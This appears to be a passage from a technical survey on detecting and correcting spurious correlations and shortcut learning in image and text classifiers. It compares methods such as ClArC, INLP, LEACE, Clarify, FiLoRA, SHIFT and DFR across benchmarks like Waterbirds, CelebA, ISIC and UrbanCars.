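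In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) turned this into a cycle of finding an artefact, locating it, correcting the network and testing it again. They applied the cycle to X-rays of children's hands and to ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs. In the X-rays, networks estimated a child's age partly from the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the left hand. The images are scaled so that all hands appear similar in size, which makes the letter look larger when the child's hand is smaller.

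The concept direction also replaces much of the manual labelling. A heat map of v·a(x) shows where the artefact is in an image, and a threshold turns the map into a mask. Pahde and colleagues used these masks to cut plasters out of some skin photographs and paste them onto others for testing. They also used the masks for the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, which had required people to mark each image.

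Pasted plasters lowered the accuracy of a VGG-16 network from 80.1% to 71.5%. P-ClArC raised it to 73.0%, A-ClArC to 73.1% and the pixel penalty to 74.4%. Accuracy may be impossible to recover fully, because a plaster can cover part of the lesion. The pixel penalty reduced the share of the heat map that fell on the plasters from 45.5% to 14.3%, while either form of ClArC reduced it only to about 42%.

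Heat maps and accuracy did not always improve together. In another test, Pahde and colleagues inserted text into the images of one class. A-ClArC raised an EfficientNet's accuracy on images with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, although the text's share of the heat map rose slightly. On VGG-16, the same method raised accuracy only from 19.1% to 21.0%. They had tuned only the last dense layers, and suggest the text was too strong a signal for that to be enough.

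*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle by using the concept direction to search images labelled artefact-free for artefacts that people or clustering missed. The corrected labels then give a better direction.

### Finding the right direction

The weights of a linear classifier are a poor estimate of a concept direction, even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose two neurons share some noise n, and t is 1 if the artefact is present and 0 otherwise:

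a₁ = t + n

a₂ = n

The best way to detect the artefact is to subtract the second neuron from the first, so the classifier learns weights proportional to (1, −1). But adding the artefact to an image changes only the first neuron, so the artefact's true direction is (1, 0). If the network's prediction depends on a₁ + a₂, its weights (1, 1) have no component along (1, −1), so projecting that direction out leaves the artefact's effect on the prediction unchanged.

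Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore recommend a different estimate:

v = Σ (a(x) − ā)·(t − t̄)

Here ā and t̄ are averages over the examples. The result points from the mean of the examples without the artefact to the mean of those with it, in this case (1, 0). To compare the estimates, they inserted artefacts into images and measured how the activations changed. In a VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the average change was over 0.9 for this estimate and below 0.6 for every kind of linear classifier. They could run this test only on inserted artefacts, because natural ones can't be added or removed as cleanly.

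### Penalising the gradient along the direction

Dreyer and colleagues also changed the correction itself. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds a penalty to the training loss:

(∇ₐ f(a(x)) · v)²

f is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and the gradient measures how its output changes with each activation. The penalty is zero when a small step along v does not change the output. It resembles the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, but needs only one direction instead of a mask for every image. For a last layer with weights w, it is simply (w·v)².

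RR-ClArC can apply its penalty to one class at a time. Dreyer and colleagues added a time stamp to ImageNet photographs of the tench, a fish, and wanted the network to ignore the stamp for "tench" but not for "digital clock". P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes that need such features, but RR-ClArC did not when it penalised only the "tench" score.

For a medical test, they hid a text message in the skin photographs by overwriting the last two or three bits of each pixel value. People can hardly see the change, and it covers the whole image, so no mask can separate it from the lesion. In training, only images of one class carried the message. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy when every test image carries the message.

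| ISIC accuracy (%), clean / with message | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.2 / 34.9 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 62.9 |
| Pixel penalty | 76.7 / 42.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 83.1 / 68.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 / 49.0 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 / 49.5 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 77.7 / 72.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC raised accuracy by 13 to 22 points on images with the message and lowered it by 2 to 6 points on clean images. Dreyer and colleagues expected some loss because the artefact's direction may also carry useful information. P-ClArC left the EfficientNet nearly unusable, which shows how risky it is to project out a direction without retraining.

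They also tested a correlation that occurs naturally in CelebA, where people with visible collars are less often blond. On images with collars, RR-ClArC raised a ResNet-18's accuracy in recognising blond hair from 58.3% to 75.3%, but lowered it by one point on the ordinary test set. The pixel penalty did almost as well on the collar images, with 74.7%, because a mask can mark a collar.

### Erasing a concept from the features

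ClArC looks for the direction of one artefact. Linear concept erasure is stricter and aims to change the features so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the concept, projects out the probe's weight direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. LEACE, a later method, computes without repetition the smallest change to the features, in mean squared distance, that makes their average the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages guarantee that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

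Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that the probe may not represent the concept. Earlier researchers had pointed out that a probe can gain accuracy by using core features if the concept correlates with the class. Kumar and colleagues prove the stronger result that a probe can use core features even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly and the core features add no accuracy.

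Their proof concerns max-margin probes. Suppose a probe uses only the concept's features, and the core features agree with the concept on the examples nearest to the probe's boundary. Giving the core features a little weight then moves all of these examples further from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough change does not make any of them the new nearest example. The margin therefore grows, which means the original probe did not have the maximum margin.

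In a small example of the damage, each image has a background feature, positive for water, and a bird feature, positive for waterbirds. In this dataset, images of birds on unusual backgrounds happen to have stronger background features.

| | Background, bird | After erasing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Landbird on water | 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Landbird on land | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
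| Waterbird on land | −3, 1 | −2, 2 |

A probe for water that uses only the background feature is always right, with a margin of 1. The max-margin probe weights both features equally. It is also always right, and its margin is 2/√2, or about 1.41, for all four kinds of image. Erasing its direction leaves the bird feature at zero for the two common groups, so a classifier that used only the bird feature can no longer recognise them. The birds on unusual backgrounds still reveal the background, so INLP trains a second probe and erases the one remaining direction, which leaves nothing of either feature.

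### Testing erasure on clean classifiers

To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues first trained classifiers that did not use the concept. Each classifier's training examples all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the class. A good erasure method should not change these classifiers' predictions.

The main experiments used features from the language model RoBERTa on MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, and on two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. Kumar and colleagues varied how often the class and the concept agreed in the data given to INLP and kept the final classifier frozen. After enough rounds of INLP, the MultiNLI classifier did no better than guessing whenever the correlation was above zero. The accuracy of the tweet classifiers, which also had two classes, fell below 60%.

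Stopping INLP early does not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, the concept was sentence length, and class and concept agreed in 80% of the examples. When the clean classifier's accuracy began to fall, which is a common signal to stop, changing the sentence length shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25%. INLP had made the classifier depend on length, which it originally ignored. For the same reason, a fall in accuracy after erasure does not prove that the original classifier used the concept.

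Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the features so that a probe for the concept fails. On MultiNLI, it reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and it made a clean classifier start to rely on them. On the tweets, it did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

The objection is strongest when class and concept correlate in the data used for erasure. When the two were uncorrelated, INLP did not reduce the MultiNLI classifier to guessing. But on the artificial dataset, repeated erasure eventually destroyed the classifier at every level of correlation, so balancing the data does not fully answer the objection.

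Using averages instead of a probe does not avoid the problem either. Suppose 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds, 95% of those on land are landbirds, and each feature is either +1 or −1. The difference between the average water image and the average land image is then 2 for the background feature and 1.8 for the bird feature. LEACE has to make both differences zero. No method could meet LEACE's goal and keep the bird feature intact, because the bird alone predicts the background correctly 95% of the time.

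Comparing waterbirds only with other waterbirds gives a difference of 2 for the background and 0 for the bird, which is the right direction. Anders and colleagues do this in their simplest version of A-ClArC, comparing examples with and without the artefact within one class. This comparison requires knowing both the class and the concept for each example, which is the same information as a group label. Anyone who has these labels could also use them for DFR.

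### Clarify: describing the error in a phrase

Image-text models can supply the concept labels from a description. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for people without machine learning expertise. It shows images of one class, with correctly classified images on one side and misclassified images on the other. The user completes a sentence about what the misclassified images contain, for example with "forest".

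CLIP then scores how well each image matches the phrase by turning both into vectors and computing the cosine of the angle between them. Images that score above a threshold count as showing the concept. The interface displays this split and a score for how well it separates errors from correct predictions, so the user can try other phrases.

Once the user has settled on a phrase, the system splits the training images of that class in the same way, into D₁ (matching) and D₂ (not matching). It keeps the feature extractor frozen and retrains the last layer:

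minimise over W: max(mean loss on D₁, mean loss on D₂)

This is group DRO on the last layer, with groups derived from a phrase. Unlike concept erasure, it does not change the features, so a badly chosen phrase can produce bad weights but cannot remove core information from h(x).

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table gives the results with frozen CLIP ResNet-50 features.

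| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| ERM, classes balanced | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, mean over users | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| DFR | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Group DRO | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

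On CelebA, the typical user came within 7 points of DFR without any group labels. On Waterbirds, the typical user gained 6 points over ERM in worst-group accuracy but lost 12 in average accuracy. The best of the 26 users outperformed DFR on Waterbirds, but that comparison is selective.

Even the mean is somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues used each person's phrase that led to the highest worst-group accuracy, and finding that phrase requires group labels. A real user would have to go by the score in the interface. The phrases varied widely in quality. For Waterbirds, they included "forest" and "water" but also "wings" and "eyes". On CelebA, some participants noticed that the classifier often failed on people with darker or bleached blond hair, a problem outside the standard groups.

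### Clarify on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues wrote the phrases themselves and found 31 subsets of images on which an ordinary classifier did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult subsets from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

Part of this gain may arise because they chose the subsets by looking for errors in the validation images and then measured the improvement on validation images. Subsets chosen because one classifier fails on them will tend to look easier for any other classifier. However, subsets from an automatic method, Bias-to-Text, did not improve after retraining (45.2% before, 44.3% after). That method often proposed words closely related to the class, such as "goat" for "bighorn".

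Many of the 31 phrases also describe a kind of object rather than a spurious cue, such as "tea cup" for "cup" and "black minivan" for "minivan". Like GEORGE, Clarify improves accuracy on difficult subclasses, whatever makes them difficult. It is also limited to what CLIP recognises, so there might be no phrase that works for a subtle medical artefact.

### FiLoRA: an instruction that changes the features used

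Clarify builds one correction into the classifier. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an instruction to adjust how much the model relies on each kind of evidence each time it runs. The instruction might be to judge a film's genre by its plot and ignore the poster's colours.

FiLoRA builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction to it. FiLoRA trains a separate correction for each kind of evidence, such as meaning, visual appearance or background:

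W′ = W + Σ_g s_g(instruction)·B_g·A_gᵀ

B_g and A_g are narrow matrices that form the correction for evidence group g. The gate s_g is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the instruction. During training, instructions to use core evidence come with the true label, while instructions to use spurious evidence come with a substitute label derived from that evidence, such as the genre that the poster's appearance suggests. Training therefore requires someone who knows the spurious cues in advance and can turn them into labels.

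Chung and colleagues measured how strongly the log-probability of the correct answer responded to small changes in the gates:

| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The instructions changed the balance in the intended direction, even when reworded or combined. When Chung and colleagues assigned the corrections to groups at random, the difference between core and spurious gates nearly disappeared. In a separate test, removing spurious features from the input changed FiLoRA's predictions less than those of models trained with full fine-tuning or ordinary LoRA.

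The sensitivities cover only the trained corrections. The frozen matrix W can still carry spurious information to the output when every spurious gate is at zero, and changing the gates would not reveal it. The input test is therefore better evidence that FiLoRA depends less on spurious cues. Neither test shows that FiLoRA could suppress a cue missing from its training labels.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

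A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any concept labels. It learns to rewrite each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions d_k from a long list:

a(x) ≈ c + Σ_k f_k(x)·d_k

c is a constant vector, and f_k(x) is the strength of direction k, which is zero for most inputs. People work out what a direction means afterwards, from the inputs that activate it. No probe is involved, so the particular mistake that Kumar and colleagues describe cannot occur. But if two things nearly always appear together in the autoencoder's training data, it may still give them a single direction.

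Marks and colleagues used such directions for feedback in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the directions that most affect a language-model classifier, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and sets their strengths to zero. FIND does something similar with neurons, and SpuFix with principal components. In the penultimate layer, setting the strength f_k(x) of direction d_k to zero subtracts f_k(x)·(W_i·d_k) from the logit of class i, where W_i is the row of weights for that class.

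The test task was to infer a person's occupation from their biography. Gender and occupation matched in every training example, so only human judgement could determine which of the two the classifier should use. Switching off the gender-related directions made the classifier better at identifying occupation on balanced biographies and worse at identifying gender.

SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned the procedure into a metric for removing spurious correlations:

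score = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

A_biased is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the correlated data, A_edited is its accuracy after the chosen directions are switched off, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these were 65%, 80% and 95%, the score would be 0.5. The metric is used to compare autoencoders with each other, so a high score does not show that an autoencoder works better than a simpler method such as DFR or a single concept direction.

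## The methods tested side by side, from 2023

Most papers compare a new method with its close relatives, under conditions that suit the new method. A few studies test methods from different families under the same conditions. The broadest, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models.

### Four kinds of shift

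Yang and colleagues treat spurious correlation as one of four ways in which training and test data can differ. They describe an input by its core features and an attribute a, such as the background, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of class y into three factors:

P(y | core, a) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] · [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] · P(y)

The three factors are the evidence from the core features, the evidence from the attribute, and how common the class is. In the Waterbirds training set, land is about 19 times as common behind a landbird as behind a waterbird, and landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds. If the background depends only on the class, the odds against a waterbird on land are therefore about 63 to 1 before the core features are considered. Balancing the classes lowers these odds to 19 to 1, and balancing the groups makes them even. Class balancing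 can therefore help a rare group without changing the spurious correlation, if the group belongs to a rare class.

The study balanced the training of the last layer and the feature extractor separately to test which part of a network needs correcting. It also sorted the datasets by their main kind of shift.

| Main kind of shift | Gain over ERM from balancing the last layer (points) | Gain from balancing the extractor (points) |
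|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some classes are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some attribute values are missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Training a new last layer helped with spurious correlations and rare classes but not with the other two shifts. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are not always good enough, but the gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for this.

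In the main comparison, no method had group labels, even for tuning. Methods that need groups used the classes instead, so Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) became class-balanced retraining. It still had the highest average worst-group accuracy, 66.2% against 59.9% for ERM and 64.5% for group DRO. All of its gain over ERM came from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. On the other eight, it averaged slightly worse than ERM.

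All four of those datasets have unbalanced classes. MetaShift is the only dataset with a spurious correlation and no other shift: its cats are mostly indoors and its dogs mostly outdoors. DFR scored 81.4% on it, against 82.1% for ERM. DFR's failure to beat ERM there may also be because the smallest group is not very rare, at 8.6% of the training images. Waterbirds also gives DFR an advantage, because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. The older class-balanced refit of Kang and colleagues, which uses the training data, scored 76.3% on Waterbirds, against 89.0% for DFR. Without Waterbirds, the refit's average would be about a percentage point higher than DFR's.

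### Tuning without group labels

Earlier work had found that worst-group accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when researchers chose a model's settings by average accuracy instead of using group labels. Yang and colleagues tried other rules on six datasets and compared each with an oracle that always picks the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's on average. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which needs no group labels, reduced that gap to 1.8 points, although it was 5.0 points on CelebA.

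This rule works when the worst group lowers the accuracy of its whole class. It can fail when the spurious feature predicts both classes equally well. On data like the Waterbirds training set, a network that used only the background would get 95% of each class right, so accuracy on the worst class would still look fine.

Worst-group accuracy can also hide a loss of precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision for their worst class. For example, a network that labels more people blond will find more blond men, but more of its "blond" predictions may be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that this matters in medical diagnosis.

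### Group labels against explanations

Their benchmark includes no methods based on explanations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender, tests three such methods alongside DFR and group DRO. Two of the three are forms of Class Artifact Compensation. P-ClArC projects out a concept direction, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it.

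The third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses a generator to alter each image slightly until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then says whether the true class has changed. Suppose a network relies on a watermark to detect smiles. The generator may make the watermark bolder without changing the mouth. The teacher then rejects the new prediction, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

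Delzer and Bender wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce. They used five tasks:

- Squares: judge the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the spurious attribute.
- Smiling: detect smiles in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark as the spurious attribute.
- Blond: detect blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute.
- Camelyon17: find cancer in tissue images, with the hospital's colour cast as the spurious attribute.
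- Follicles: judge the growth stage of ovarian follicles, with their size as the spurious attribute.

Every dataset except Follicles had 800 training and 200 validation images and came in two versions. In one, the spurious attribute matched the class in 98% of the images of both classes, which left two rare groups. In the other, only one class had this imbalance, which left one rare group. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Every method had to correct the same ResNet-18, trained from random weights. For the four methods that need group labels, the table gives results with the true labels. Its last row averages the nine tests.

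| Average-group / worst-group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, one | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, two | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
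| Smiling, one | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, two | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, one | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, two | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
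| Camelyon17, one | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy in six of the nine tests. RR-ClArC came second overall and beat both DFR and group DRO in seven tests, using the same labels. In worst-group accuracy, though, RR-ClArC nearly matched CFKD, and group DRO was level with P-ClArC. Each test used only one starting network, so the variation between runs is unknown.

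CFKD also had advantages. Bender is the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced it. Its teacher here was a second network trained on group-balanced data, so CFKD indirectly received information about the rare groups that was not available to the other methods. CFKD needs no group labels, but it produced four altered images for each original, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images, four times the number of group labels in the other methods' data.

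This study tested a weak version of DFR. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender fitted the last layer to a balanced part of the training set, which was just 32 images in most tests. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly already, leaving almost no loss to reduce. Delzer and Bender also left out the L1 penalty and the averaging over subsamples that Kirichenko and colleagues had used. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network had classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR gained 10 points.

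Delzer and Bender suggest that changing only the last layer may also not be enough for simple features such as brightness. Their own CFKD results are evidence against this, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5% on the version of Squares where DFR reached 52.1%. Evidently, the features were good enough there, but DFR lacked suitable data to reweight them.

### Choosing a model with two images

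The explanation-based methods have many settings, such as the layer in which to look for the concept direction. Delzer and Bender chose these settings by average-group accuracy on the validation set, where each rare group had two images. If a setting leaves the network with 50% accuracy on a rare group, the network has a 25% chance of getting both images right. With 20 such settings, the chance that at least one gives two correct answers is 99.7%, assuming their results are independent.

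The settings chosen for P-ClArC were not always the best ones. On one version of Blond, it worked best at the sixth layer, but results on the validation set favoured the first. On Follicles, it scored 76.6% with the chosen settings, while another way of estimating the concept direction would have given 81.1%.

RR-ClArC was the hardest to tune. Its best settings did not carry over between datasets, or even between two versions of the same dataset, and small changes to them could alter its accuracy drastically. Some runs needed over 200 passes through the data, compared with the ten that Dreyer and colleagues had used. Delzer and Bender therefore doubt that results with RR-ClArC are easy to reproduce. Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to choose from, which reduced the risk of picking one that looked good by chance but failed.

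*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a different weakness in A-ClArC, the variant that adds the artefact to training examples. In its comparison, A-ClArC reduced reliance on planted patterns but lowered accuracy on inputs both with and without them.

### Group labels from heat maps

Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, the method of clustering heat maps that Anders and colleagues had used to find artefacts.

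SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine tests. The labels were almost perfect for Squares, but in one version of Smiling, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. On Blond, the images tended to cluster by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, a black bar in a few images drew attention away from the colour cast. The background colour and the black bar may also be real spurious features, but there were no labels to check this. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to outline the clusters by hand on a plot, already knowing what they were looking for.

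In the five tests with usable labels, the mean average-group accuracy of the four methods was 1 to 4 points lower than with true labels. RR-ClArC was the least stable. On Follicles, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. On one version of Squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although only three of the 1,000 labels had changed.

### What each method asks of its user

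Comparisons often group methods by where they need labels for the spurious attribute, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does. This grouping leaves out how much time people spend on inspection and whether they must know the spurious feature beforehand. Earlier methods typically require that knowledge, according to *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025). The table compares the main methods on all these points, using figures from each method's own experiments.

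| Method | What the user supplies | Spurious feature known beforehand? | What is retrained | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images (5,994 on Waterbirds) | Yes | Whole network | The network memorises the rare examples |
| BARACK | 64 labelled examples per group | Yes | Whole network | Rare examples are costly to find |
| GEORGE | Class labels | No | Whole network | Clusters do not match the groups |
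| DFR | Group labels for held-out images (1,199 on Waterbirds) | Yes | Last layer | Too few rare images; entangled features |
| AFR | Class labels, plus group labels for tuning | For tuning | Last layer | The network's mistakes are not the rare group |
| FIND | Ten answers for each of 30 features | No | Last layer | A rejected feature also carries core information |
| SpuFix | 13 hours of inspection for all of ImageNet | No | Nothing | People miss a feature, or its direction does not transfer |
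| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Images with and without a concept | Yes, or found in heat maps | Nothing or later layers (P-ClArC); the network (RR-ClArC) | Wrong direction; unstable settings |
| Clarify | A phrase, after about 3 minutes with the errors | No | Last layer | CLIP does not recognise the concept |
| CFKD | Verdicts on about 4,000 altered images | No | Last layer | The altered images are hard to judge |

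A "no" in the third column means that the method can start without a named spurious feature. A person still has to notice the feature while using FIND, SpuFix or Clarify, but not while using GEORGE.

Mistakes also have worse consequences in some methods than in others. A poor phrase in Clarify wastes a few minutes. When CFKD failed on one version of Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images and could not tell what was wrong with them. A pathologist might have been able to, but pathologists' time is expensive.

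### What Waterbirds and CelebA leave out

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one spurious attribute with two values. The datasets name and label this attribute, so a method that needs this information is at no disadvantage. Worst-group accuracy covers only the four groups that the labels define, so it would not detect reliance on some other cue. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that a high score also does not show that the features have lost the spurious information.

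The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars. Its makers pasted each car onto an urban or country background beside a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object are both spurious attributes, and combining them with the car's class gives eight groups. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) measures how far accuracy falls when the background, the object or both match the wrong class.

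| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Drop, wrong background | Drop, wrong object | Drop, both wrong | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 20.0 |
| EIIL | 98.0 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 55.9 | 25.1 |
| Sebra | 91.9 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 60.3 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 88.5 |
| Peel | 97.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 94.1 |

With ERM, accuracy drops about 10 points when either cue alone is wrong, but 61 points when both are, so a test that varied only the background would have missed most of the problem. Adding up logits shows how two wrong cues can cause an error when one doesn't. Suppose the car contributes 3 to the correct score, and each cue adds or subtracts 2. With one wrong cue, the score is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and the prediction is still correct. With two, it is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the prediction is wrong.

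EIIL, which infers the groups, had scored above 80% on both Waterbirds and CelebA in BARACK's comparison. It was tuned with group labels there but not here, so the second cue may not explain the whole difference. The method from *ShortcutProbe* (2025) did far better with only class labels for the validation set. Peel, the paper's own method, scored highest, but it used a list made by hand.

Correcting for one spurious cue can also make a network rely more on another, as in Khani and Liang's example with two spurious features. Sebra, another method without group labels, halved the drop in accuracy from a wrong background, but the drop from a wrong object grew. That increase may be due to chance, since the drop from a wrong object varied by 8 points between runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot detect such trade-offs because it covers only one attribute at a time.

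Each extra cue makes balanced data harder to collect. Two classes and m two-valued cues form 2^(m+1) groups, which is 8 groups for two cues and 2,048 for ten. If two independent cues each disagree with the class in 5% of images, both disagree in 0.25%, so finding 100 such images would require searching about 40,000.

### Image-text models

Models such as CLIP can classify images from a description of each class, without training on the task. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of them this way. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship.

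| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size made no measurable difference to robustness on UrbanCars, although results on CelebA suggest that larger models are more robust. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did 4.2 points worse on average on the worst group of UrbanCars, with about as many gains as losses. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on that group.

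They attribute the weaker correlations to the second spurious attribute. But UrbanCars also differs from CelebA in its subject and its pasted images, and they did not test a version with only one cue. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were better at rejecting spurious images, including those of Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP was more robust to these images than linear classifiers were, but it did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text inside images, neither of which can show up as a problem on Waterbirds or CelebA.

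Researchers can still misidentify the cause of a model's errors when they use a more realistic benchmark. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined the CounterAnimals benchmark and traced CLIP's errors to differences between the photographs other than background, such as viewpoint and the size of the animal, and to confusion between similar species. Researchers had previously blamed the errors mainly on backgrounds.
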